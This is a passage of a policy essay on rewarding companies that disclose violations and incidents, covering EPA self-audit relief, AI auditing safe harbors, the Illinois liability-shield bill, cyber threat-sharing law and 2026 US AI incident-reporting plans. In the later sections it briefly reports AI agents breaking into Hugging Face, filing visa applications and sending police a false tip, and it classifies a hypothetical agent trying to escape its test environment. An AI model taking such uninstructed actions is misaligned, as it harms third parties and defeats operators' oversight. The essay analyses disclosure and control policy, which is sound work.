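However, a comparison of 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 violators that didn't use it found no sign that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure. But authorities had already caught every company in the second group breaking the law, and many had presumably been inspected, which would make any effect of inspections hard to see. The Short and Toffel result seems more believable, but the disagreement is a good reason not to treat it as settled.

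As of August 2001, according to the list in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, 25 American states had given companies a privilege that kept environmental audits out of court, and 21 offered some immunity from penalties. The EPA called such laws "secrecy and amnesty" and threatened to take back regulatory authority from states that passed them. Short and Toffel found some evidence that immunity encouraged disclosure, but none that the audit privilege did.

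The privilege closely resembles the one that hospitals have for their analyses of medical errors. Its failure to increase disclosure makes sense, because a company can use it without telling the regulator anything. It might still have encouraged companies to do more audits, which a study of disclosures couldn't detect.

The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes later work by Short and Toffel on whether companies keep their promises to police themselves. Close observation by regulators helped more than threats of punishment did. An AI regulator that can impose huge fines but never visits a developer would have only the less useful of these two tools.

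### Do companies that confess behave better afterwards?

A disclosure about batteries could still be useful if the companies that make it are careful ones, because the regulator could then spend less time on them and more on everyone else. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that regulators did shift their attention away from companies that disclosed violations. Companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves also improved their compliance and environmental performance, so on average they seem to have deserved the lighter scrutiny.

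In a 2008 version of the paper, Toffel and Short reported that after committing to self-policing, facilities with clean records had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, but they found no evidence of improvement among facilities with worse records.

These studies can't show that penalty relief caused the improvement. A company that has just hired a better environmental manager might disclose old violations and pollute less, but it would have polluted less even without the policy. Compliance records can also improve because inspectors visit less often, although that wouldn't explain fewer toxic releases as easily.

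The results make the suspicion about distraction more worrying. If disclosing a minor violation leads to fewer inspections, a company with serious violations to hide has a reason to disclose minor ones. Regulators can limit this by reducing inspections only for companies with a good record, and by continuing some random checks on all companies.

### A safe harbor for AI auditors

The January 2026 paper on frontier AI auditing by Brundage and colleagues proposes a different kind of protection, "targeted safe harbors" for auditing and safety research done in good faith. Auditors would be protected only if they followed established best practices. Brundage and colleagues also want to avoid a liability gap, in which someone is harmed and nobody can be held responsible.

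Such a rule could help a researcher who has to break a company's terms of use to test its safeguards, or an auditor who worries about being sued over an unfavourable report. It would not help a developer whose violation the auditor finds. EPA's policy instead reduces fines for companies that report their own violations. The two would work well together, because a regulator has trouble telling whether a company has reported everything. Pfaff and Sanchirico's model assumes truthful disclosure, and they acknowledge that real companies may report only their milder violations. An auditor could check the company's account before the regulator reduced the fine.

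The auditor would have to be trustworthy too. Brundage and colleagues also propose a non-profit body that would oversee auditors and could revoke their accreditation. A regulator could accept confirmations only from accredited auditors, so a careless or overly friendly auditor would risk losing its business.

### A skipped evaluation

In a hypothetical case, a law requires developers to test every model for hacking ability before releasing it, and the regulator has copied EPA's policy. On 1 March, a developer's routine internal audit finds that staff released a model in January without the test because they were behind schedule.

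The developer has until 22 March to report the omission and until 30 April to correct it. The developer runs the test, then changes its release software so that nobody can launch a model without a test result. If it has done nothing similar before and cooperates, it meets most of the conditions easily.

Because discovery must be voluntary, a developer might not qualify for relief if a compulsory outside audit, like the one Illinois will require, had turned up the skipped test. A regulator probably shouldn't waive a fine for a discovery that would have happened anyway, but it would have to explain this clearly, or developers might assume that audits never lead to relief.

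The condition about serious harm is harder to apply. The developer has to report by 22 March but may not finish the test until late April. If the test shows that the model can break into hospital networks, the regulator could decide that releasing it had risked serious harm and refuse the discount, so the developer would have to report before knowing whether it qualified. One solution would be to withdraw relief only if the omission had actually caused serious harm, or if the developer had kept the model available after learning that it was dangerous.

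Whether a developer reports also depends on how much it profited from the violation. Suppose the total fine is $10 million and the regulator has a 20% chance of discovering that the developer skipped the test. If skipping it saved only $500,000, the developer pays $500,000 to report, compared with an expected $2 million if it stays silent, so it reports. But if releasing the model early brought in $6 million of extra profit, and the regulator counts that as part of the same $10 million fine, reporting costs $6 million. That is more than the expected $2 million, so the developer stays silent.

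To make reporting cheaper than staying silent in the second case, the regulator would need either a better than 60% chance of finding the omission or a fine of more than $30 million for developers it catches. It could also let the developer keep some of the profit, but that would reward developers for rushing. Without one of these changes, developers would probably use an AI version of EPA's policy to report many late forms but few of the skipped tests that helped them beat rivals to market.

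### Protection from victims' lawsuits

Now suppose criminals use the untested model to shut down hospital computers, and 150 patients suffer serious injuries. Under the EPA's approach, the patients could sue even if the regulator reduced the fine. If their claims came to $300 million, the reduction would make little difference to the developer's total bill.

An Illinois bill that OpenAI supported in April 2026 would have helped with the larger amount. Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" from a frontier model if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). The developer would also have to publish safety and transparency reports (Tolomia, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, 2026).

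Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) lists the harms the bill covered, including the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, at least $1 billion in property damage, and the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million of computing, according to text quoted in The New American's *OpenAI Backs Bill Shielding AI Firms From Liability in Mass-harm Scenarios*.

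According to BillTrack50, a developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety and security requirements or by signing a suitable agreement with a US federal agency. The whole act would have stopped applying if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

The 150 patients would probably recover nothing from the developer if it had been merely careless and had published its reports. The shield would apply only when the harm was large enough to count as a catastrophe, so if the attack had injured only 99 people and stayed below the other thresholds, the victims could have sued as usual.

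OpenAI argued that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems while still letting people and businesses use them. The company also told Fortune (2026) that it had worked with lawmakers in California and New York on safety frameworks and penalties. There is a reasonable argument for some limit on liability, because a developer that could be ruined by an accident has a strong incentive to keep few records.

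Gabriel Weil, a Touro University law professor who co-wrote the auditing paper, called the Illinois bill "pretty indefensible". He told Fortune that it would give developers almost complete protection from liability for extreme events in return for very little. That criticism seems right. EPA gives relief for a particular violation, and only after the company has reported and corrected it. The bill's published conditions concerned general safety documents, which a developer could post long before an accident and without ever reporting one.

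The bill could also have discouraged audits, which is the problem Pfaff and Sanchirico raised, but with much more money at stake. A developer that discovers the skipped test and keeps selling the model looks reckless, while one that never checked may only look careless. A court might decide that deliberately avoiding the truth is also reckless, but the victims would have to prove that the developer did so deliberately.

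State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 4 February 2026, and it reached the Senate's committee on AI and social media two weeks later. It was still there in early April, and PPC Land (2026) gave 24 April as the latest committee deadline. The frontier AI law that Illinois has since enacted contains no such shield.

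## US protection for sharing cyber threats and the 2026 plan for AI incidents

The federal Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields American companies from lawsuits on much narrower terms than the Illinois bill. It protects a company from being sued for warning others about a cyberattack, but not for carelessly letting the attack happen. In late 2026, the White House was looking for ways to encourage companies to share information about AI incidents too, while the 2015 Act was weeks from expiring.

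### What the 2015 Act protects

The Act covers cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. An indicator describes an attack or a weakness, such as the internet addresses intruders used or the software flaw they exploited. A defensive measure is a way of detecting or blocking an attack. Sharing is voluntary, but a company must first remove personal details it knows are unrelated to the threat.

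Suppose a bank discovers that intruders got in through a flaw in its payment software. It sends a description of the flaw and the intruders' IP addresses to the federal government and two rival banks.

The bank is immune from lawsuits over sharing the warning. A court must dismiss, for example, a supplier's claim that the bank broke a confidentiality agreement by sharing it. CNA notes that the immunity also covers the bank's monitoring of its own network, which might otherwise violate wiretapping or surveillance rules. The bank generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's channel for the immunity to cover what it tells the government. Customers who lost money can still sue over the bank's poor security, because their complaint is about the break-in, not the warning.

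The warning is also exempt from federal and state public-records requests. Under the ordinary federal exemption, the bank might have to show that it customarily keeps such information private. The 2015 Act requires officials to withhold the warning without that proof.

Giving a privileged document to an outsider can destroy the privilege, but under the Act, the bank doesn't lose legal privilege or trade secret protection by sending indicators to the government. The Act preserves only a privilege the bank already has, so if the same facts appear in ordinary company emails, the customers' lawyers can still demand those emails.

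Federal, state and local authorities may not use the shared indicators to regulate the bank's lawful activities or take enforcement action over them. They can use the indicators when writing general rules on computer security and investigating certain serious crimes. A regulator could argue that the protection doesn't cover illegally poor security, because that isn't a "lawful" activity. The regulator can also build a case from other evidence.

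Finally, the bank and its rivals don't violate competition law by exchanging indicators or helping each other respond to the attack. The exemption doesn't allow them to fix prices, divide up customers, organise a boycott or discuss future competitive plans.

These protections go further than California's frontier AI law, which offers only confidentiality, but they cover only a small set of technical facts. The bank can safely report which flaw the intruders used. The detail its lawyers would worry about, that a manager had postponed the repair for two months, probably doesn't count as a protected indicator.

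The same problem would limit the Act's use for AI incidents. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the flaws they exploited would probably have counted as indicators, but an explanation of how training had produced the behaviour probably would not have. The Act would be even less relevant to the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia's police, because the model didn't have to defeat any computer security to send it.

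### Few companies used the government's exchange

Legal protection did not produce a steady flow of information. Before Congress passed the Act, the Department of Homeland Security admitted that settling the legal questions wouldn't automatically make companies hand over the data the government wanted (Serbu, 2015).

In 2016 the department opened Automated Indicator Sharing, a free exchange that passes indicators between computers in close to real time. The department's inspector general reported in 2020 that more organisations had joined but few were sharing indicators in return. In 2024 the inspector general reported that the number of participants had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022. The number of indicators fell by 93% in the same period, largely because one federal agency had stopped contributing over security concerns.

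The 93% figure is therefore weak evidence about companies' fear of lawsuits. The participant count is also imperfect, because some participants are industry groups that pass warnings on to many members, and companies can share directly with each other under the same Act. But the legal protections were the same in 2022 as in 2020, so they can't explain the fall. The inspector general criticised the government's efforts to recruit and keep participants. Companies also have little reason to keep reading the feed when an indicator comes without context, such as an address with no account of what the attacker did there.

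The Act has also been unreliable because its protection can lapse. It first expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress took six weeks to revive it, and then only until the end of January 2026. Goodwin (2026) described its sharing provisions as in effect in April. In mid-November it was still in force but due to expire in December, according to CNA. The Act still protects information that companies shared before an expiry, but not what they share afterwards. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, warns that without the Act "the lawyers get a veto over the threat feeds". This overstates the problem a little, since many warnings would be legal anyway, but companies will probably share less if they have to ask their lawyers every few months whether the Act is still in force.

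### Why companies investigate breaches through lawyers

The 2015 Act helps a company send a warning during an attack. Afterwards, the company needs to analyze why the attack succeeded, and that analysis could hurt the company much more in court than the warning could.

US law can protect the analysis in two ways. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice. Work-product protection covers documents a party prepares because of a lawsuit it faces or expects. Neither covers a report the company would have written anyway to repair its systems. Companies therefore often have a law firm hire the technical investigators, so that the investigators' report looks like preparation for a lawsuit.

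Capital One, an American bank, tried this after a hacker took data on about 100 million people in the United States in 2019. It already had a contract with the security company Mandiant to investigate incidents. After the breach, its outside law firm signed a new agreement under which Mandiant would do much the same work for the same pay, but deliver its report to the lawyers. Customers sued and asked for the report.

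In May 2020 a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a report by Mandiant, and a district judge upheld the order the next month. The court found that Mandiant would have written a very similar report without any lawsuit. Capital One had first paid for the work from a budget for business expenses. It had also given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm, which suggested that the report had uses beyond the lawsuit.

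The reasoning is sound, because otherwise a company could hide any safety investigation by changing who the report is addressed to. But the ruling made it riskier to give a report to the people who could learn from it. A cautious lawyer would conclude that fewer engineers, and perhaps no regulators, should see the next report.

Target had done better in a similar dispute in 2015. It ran one investigation to understand its breach and a separate one to help its lawyers, and a court let it keep most of the second secret. A small company, unlike a large one, may be able to afford only one investigation.

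For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people, including lawyers, technical investigators, insurers and regulators. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, because a recommendation can imply that the company should have acted earlier. Lawyers also restricted direct conversation between investigators and the client's staff, and limited who could read the conclusions. Some did not allow a written report.

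Interviews can't show how often each of these things happens. Lawyers may also have good reasons for caution, since early technical theories are often wrong and a written mistake can seriously hurt a company in court. Even so, the findings are worrying because the company's own engineers, not just outsiders, may never receive a full account of what failed. Cruise is an exception because it ended up publishing its lawyers' investigation.

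Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods propose protecting investigations whether or not a lawyer runs them, while requiring companies to disclose specific technical evidence and analysis. Hospital law similarly separates a patient's chart from the later analysis of an error. The proposal would remove the reason to involve lawyers in every technical conversation. It would be hard to decide which analysis a company must disclose, because analysis is what its lawyers would most like to keep to a minimum.

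### What AI rivals may tell each other

The 2015 Act's competition exemption covers only some of what AI developers might share through the Frontier Model Forum. Suppose one member sends another these three messages:

- Criminals are using this text to get past models' safeguards and break into hospital networks, and here are the accounts they use.
- Our unreleased model can break into a hospital network without help.
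- We will delay that model until March if you delay yours.

The Act probably protects most of the warning about the criminals, because it describes a method of attack. The message about the unreleased model is harder to classify, because it might help the other company prepare but also reveals what a competitor is about to sell. The offer to delay concerns future competitive plans, which the exemption excludes. A court could treat the resulting agreement as an illegal limit on competition even if both companies had good reasons for it.

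It is therefore reasonable for firms to worry that joint delays could violate competition law, but this worry is a poor excuse for failing to warn others about an attack. In 2014, before the Act existed, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to violate competition law. They distinguished technical warnings from information about prices, output and business plans.

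Developers that want to do more can ask the Justice Department how it would treat a proposed arrangement. A favourable answer makes a government case unlikely, but a customer or smaller competitor can still sue. Private plaintiffs who win competition cases can collect three times the damages. Only Congress could give companies the kind of certainty that the 2015 Act provides for threat indicators. Any exemption would need to be narrow, because large developers could also use a safety agreement to slow down a smaller rival.

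### From a demand to voluntary practices

The US government's plans for AI began with software vulnerabilities. In July 2026 it set up a group in which AI developers and essential services could share vulnerabilities that AI had found, according to The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. It also created a clearinghouse for these vulnerabilities, called Gold Eagle, which *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) describes. These channels help a developer whose model finds a vulnerability in someone's software, but they were not designed for a developer whose model has exploited one to break into a system.

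On 4 October, President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of advisers on AI policy led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) Within days, after Anthropic disclosed that its model had filed visa applications on a live government website, the task force told developers that they must immediately disclose incidents and repair any harm. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated."

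The task force didn't specify the consequences, and a demand from a group of advisers doesn't create a legal duty. A developer could still have taken the demand seriously, because the government is a large customer and several of its agencies were already investigating the industry.

The task force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). According to Hoefer, it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way for developers to report incidents.

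On 17 October, Clayton gave the visa applications as an example of why the task force was considering compulsory reporting, according to MeriTalk. He also wanted "candid and comprehensive" talks with the companies. These aims conflict a little, because Anthropic had itself reported the visa applications to the government, and an official was now using them to argue for a stricter rule. The risk that a report will be used this way is one reason companies keep quiet. But if no company had reported anything, Clayton would have had an even stronger argument for compulsory reporting.

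The task force has 120 days to send its recommendations to the president, so they are due in early February 2027 if the count began the day the task force was created.

### The October definitions

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a control incident happens when an agent takes a significant, "uninstructed" action that undermines the explicit or implicit limits its operator has set. Those limits may define the agent's task or keep it under human oversight. A control near miss falls short of an incident but creates an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

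An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them, the event doesn't count as a control incident because the attacker's instructions are the main cause.

The table classifies five events under these definitions and the 2015 Act. The last two events are hypothetical, and the classifications are plausible but unofficial.

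| Event | Under the October practices | Under the 2015 Act |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Control incident | Protects technical details of the attack |
| Anthropic's model files visa applications on a live website | Control incident | Probably no protection |
| Anthropic's model sends police a false tip | Control incident | No protection |
| A criminal tricks an agent into attacking a hospital | Neither a control incident nor a near miss | Protects technical details of the attack |
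| An agent tries to leave its test environment and fails | Near miss, or an incident if it got past some of the controls | Might protect a description of the method |

The definition of a control incident is much broader than California's definition of a critical safety incident, because it doesn't require an injury, the prospect of a catastrophe, or any effect outside the company. A developer could still dispute whether an incident was "significant", but it would have trouble arguing that the attack on Hugging Face was not.

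Under the practices, a company should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, even if the agent used those systems only to reach its final target. The company should then meet its legal reporting duties and voluntarily tell NIST's AI testing centre and the NSA about control incidents and near misses. Its report should explain what the agent did without permission and why, as well as which system it entered. Where appropriate, the company should also tell the public as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

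The advice on evidence is that companies should keep the model's weights, tamper-resistant logs, the agent's reasoning, and even records of the actions their controls blocked. People should verify the key facts, with cross-checks by models from a different family. This would help with a problem at OpenAI, where investigators relied on one of the models involved in the attack to analyse it.

NIST doesn't punish companies, but the practices offer them nothing in return for reporting. The practices also don't mention legal privilege, and the lawyers writing in the National Law Review advise companies to consider having counsel direct their investigations and after-action reports. That advice is reasonable for a client, but it leads to the behaviour that Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods criticised. A company's lawyers may decide that nobody should write the full explanation of what went wrong, even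 though the government asks for it.

The practices may also make it easier for plaintiffs to win lawsuits against companies. The same lawyers expect the practices, though voluntary, to become a benchmark for reasonable behaviour. A plaintiff could ask why a company hadn't kept its logs, or ask to see them if it had.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* criticises the practices for a different omission, the lack of guidance for victims. Its writer, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October, and thinks the true number is probably over 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. None of those victims was training or testing an agent, so the advice wasn't written for them. Mitiga sells security services to potential victims,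 but the criticism is fair. Victims need to know how to preserve their own records and whom to call, because the developer may not contact them for months.

NIST also plans to update its main guidance on incident response and to examine what information about AI incidents organisations need to share, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### Who would get the November relief?

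On 12 November the task force met again, and this time it discussed protecting companies that come forward. Press accounts disagree about which companies.

Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that the relief was meant to encourage AI companies to report serious security incidents. An unnamed official told Bloomberg the task force had urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, or possibly longer. The official thought agencies' old standards for acting against companies might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing information. Bloomberg presented this as a change from the threats of October.

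Geller reports in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* that the task force encouraged regulators not to take enforcement action against attacked companies when AI had overwhelmed their defences. The article quotes the explanation that "the cybersecurity risk environment has changed" for organisations that until recently had reasonable protections.

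Reuters based its report, which CNA carried, on a statement from the administration. In the statement, Michael described progress on national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents. Separately, the task force discussed ways to let critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, reveal vulnerabilities and attacks "without fear of legal consequences".

The statement and Geller's account are consistent, so the relief was most likely meant for companies attacked by AI. The explanation also makes more sense for them, because a power company can say its defences were adequate until attackers got better tools, but a developer whose own agent attacked someone can't. However, Bloomberg's official may have been describing broader advice, and an AI developer can also be the victim of an attack. Until the agencies publish terms, a developer would be unwise to assume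 it has any protection.

If this reading is right, developers still faced the threat in the October demand, and the White House promised leniency only to their victims. That promise could still make developers disclose more, because every victim that feels safe reporting an attack raises q, the chance that a silent developer is exposed. Hugging Face raised that chance when it announced that it had been attacked.

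### What advice to agencies cannot do

The task force can only advise, so agencies can legally ignore it. The FTC's chair is a member and may well follow its advice. But the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic at the time, and no account of the meeting mentions an exception for cases already under way.

Other federal bodies were moving towards closer scrutiny. The Securities and Exchange Commission planned to check whether financial firms were guarding against cyberattacks, according to Law360's *SEC To Check Firms' Preparedness For AI Cyberattacks*. A week before the meeting, the Justice Department had announced its own AI task force to organise criminal and civil enforcement. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) notes that the task force will also be the department's main contact with the White House group. It could make a federal promise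 more reliable by holding prosecutors in different offices to the same policy, but so far it has made companies no such promise.

Twelve months is also short compared with the five years the government generally has to seek a civil penalty. An agency that only held back for a year could fine a company in the second year over an attack in the first. To prevent this, the agency would need to promise never to penalise a company for attacks within the period. A new administration, or new officials in this one, might also take a different view. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, attended the November meeting and lost his job the same month, according to Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026).

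State authorities don't have to follow the advice either. New York's financial regulator was already pressing banks and insurers to reconsider their cyber risks because of powerful new AI models, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*. A bank there could face a state penalty even if it satisfied every federal agency.

The lack of protection against private lawsuits is an even larger gap. Skadden's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) describes consumer lawsuits as a potent threat alongside companies' state and federal security duties. If a hospital sends a federal agency a document saying it postponed a repair, a judge can order the hospital to give the same document to its patients' lawyers. In the earlier example of the deleted customer records, cancelling the fine was not enough to make the firm report, because the customer could still sue.

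For many attacked companies, the relief would affect how much they say more than whether they report. A hospital that loses patients' personal data usually has to notify those patients anyway. But it can choose between a two-line notice and a full account of the attack that would help other hospitals, and its lawyers may not approve the full account on a promise from federal regulators alone.

Congress could do more, as it did for cyberattacks in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. The law requires companies to report serious attacks to CISA within 72 hours, under rules that the agency writes. Plaintiffs can't obtain the report or drafts made only to prepare it, or use them as evidence, but they can still obtain emails, logs and other ordinary records. Governments generally can't base enforcement on information that they got solely from the report. But if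 a company fails to report and CISA has to issue a subpoena, the agency can pass the answers to prosecutors and regulators. This gives companies a better incentive to report than general leniency would.

### Relief or an excuse for negligence?

The case for relief is strongest when an attack is new. Suppose an AI system finds an unknown flaw and uses it within an hour against a hospital whose security was good by last year's standards. If the hospital expects a fine, it may spend the first day consulting lawyers instead of reporting the attack, while the same system attacks other hospitals. Leniency would do the public little harm here, because the threat of a fine could not have led the hospital to fix a flaw it couldn't have known about.

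But that hospital may not need much relief, because many security laws require only reasonable or appropriate protection. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that what counts as reasonable is already changing as AI makes attackers more dangerous and improves defensive tools. A hospital that took reasonable care should be able to defend itself under existing law, but it would still have to pay for the defence. An investigator who knows how the attack worked may also underestimate how hard it was to foresee.

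A second hospital might know about a flaw for eight months and leave it unrepaired until an AI agent finds it and gets in. This hospital could also claim that AI overwhelmed its defences, and general leniency would excuse it. Relief would matter most to this hospital, because it would probably lose an enforcement case. Skadden expects regulators and customers to become less tolerant of companies that take weeks to install repairs. A year without penalties could lead those companies to think they can wait.

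The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, makes a similar objection to a Senate bill that would limit technology companies' liability and states' power to sue them. In *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, EPIC's director calls the bill dangerous while AI is uncovering flaws so quickly. The bill is separate from the task force's advice and would go further by binding the states, but both would reduce the pressure on companies to improve their security while attackers are getting better at breaking it.

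The answer depends partly on whether companies have to report to get the relief, which is unclear from the accounts of the meeting. Suppose a hospital faces a $5 million federal fine, and regulators have a 60% chance of discovering an attack it doesn't report, so its expected fine for staying silent is $3 million. If only hospitals that report are spared, the relief makes reporting $5 million more attractive. If all attacked hospitals are spared, it makes reporting only $2 million more attractive, because hospitals that stay silent also avoid their expected $3 million fine.

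The agencies could therefore limit the relief to companies that report promptly, share the technical evidence and repair the flaw. They could exclude companies that knew about the flaw and ignored it, as the Environmental Protection Agency excludes repeated and seriously harmful violations from its discounts. They would also have to decide what counts as an AI attack. Investigators often can't tell whether a person or an AI agent issued a command, and a company hoping to avoid a fine would have an incentive to blame the agent.
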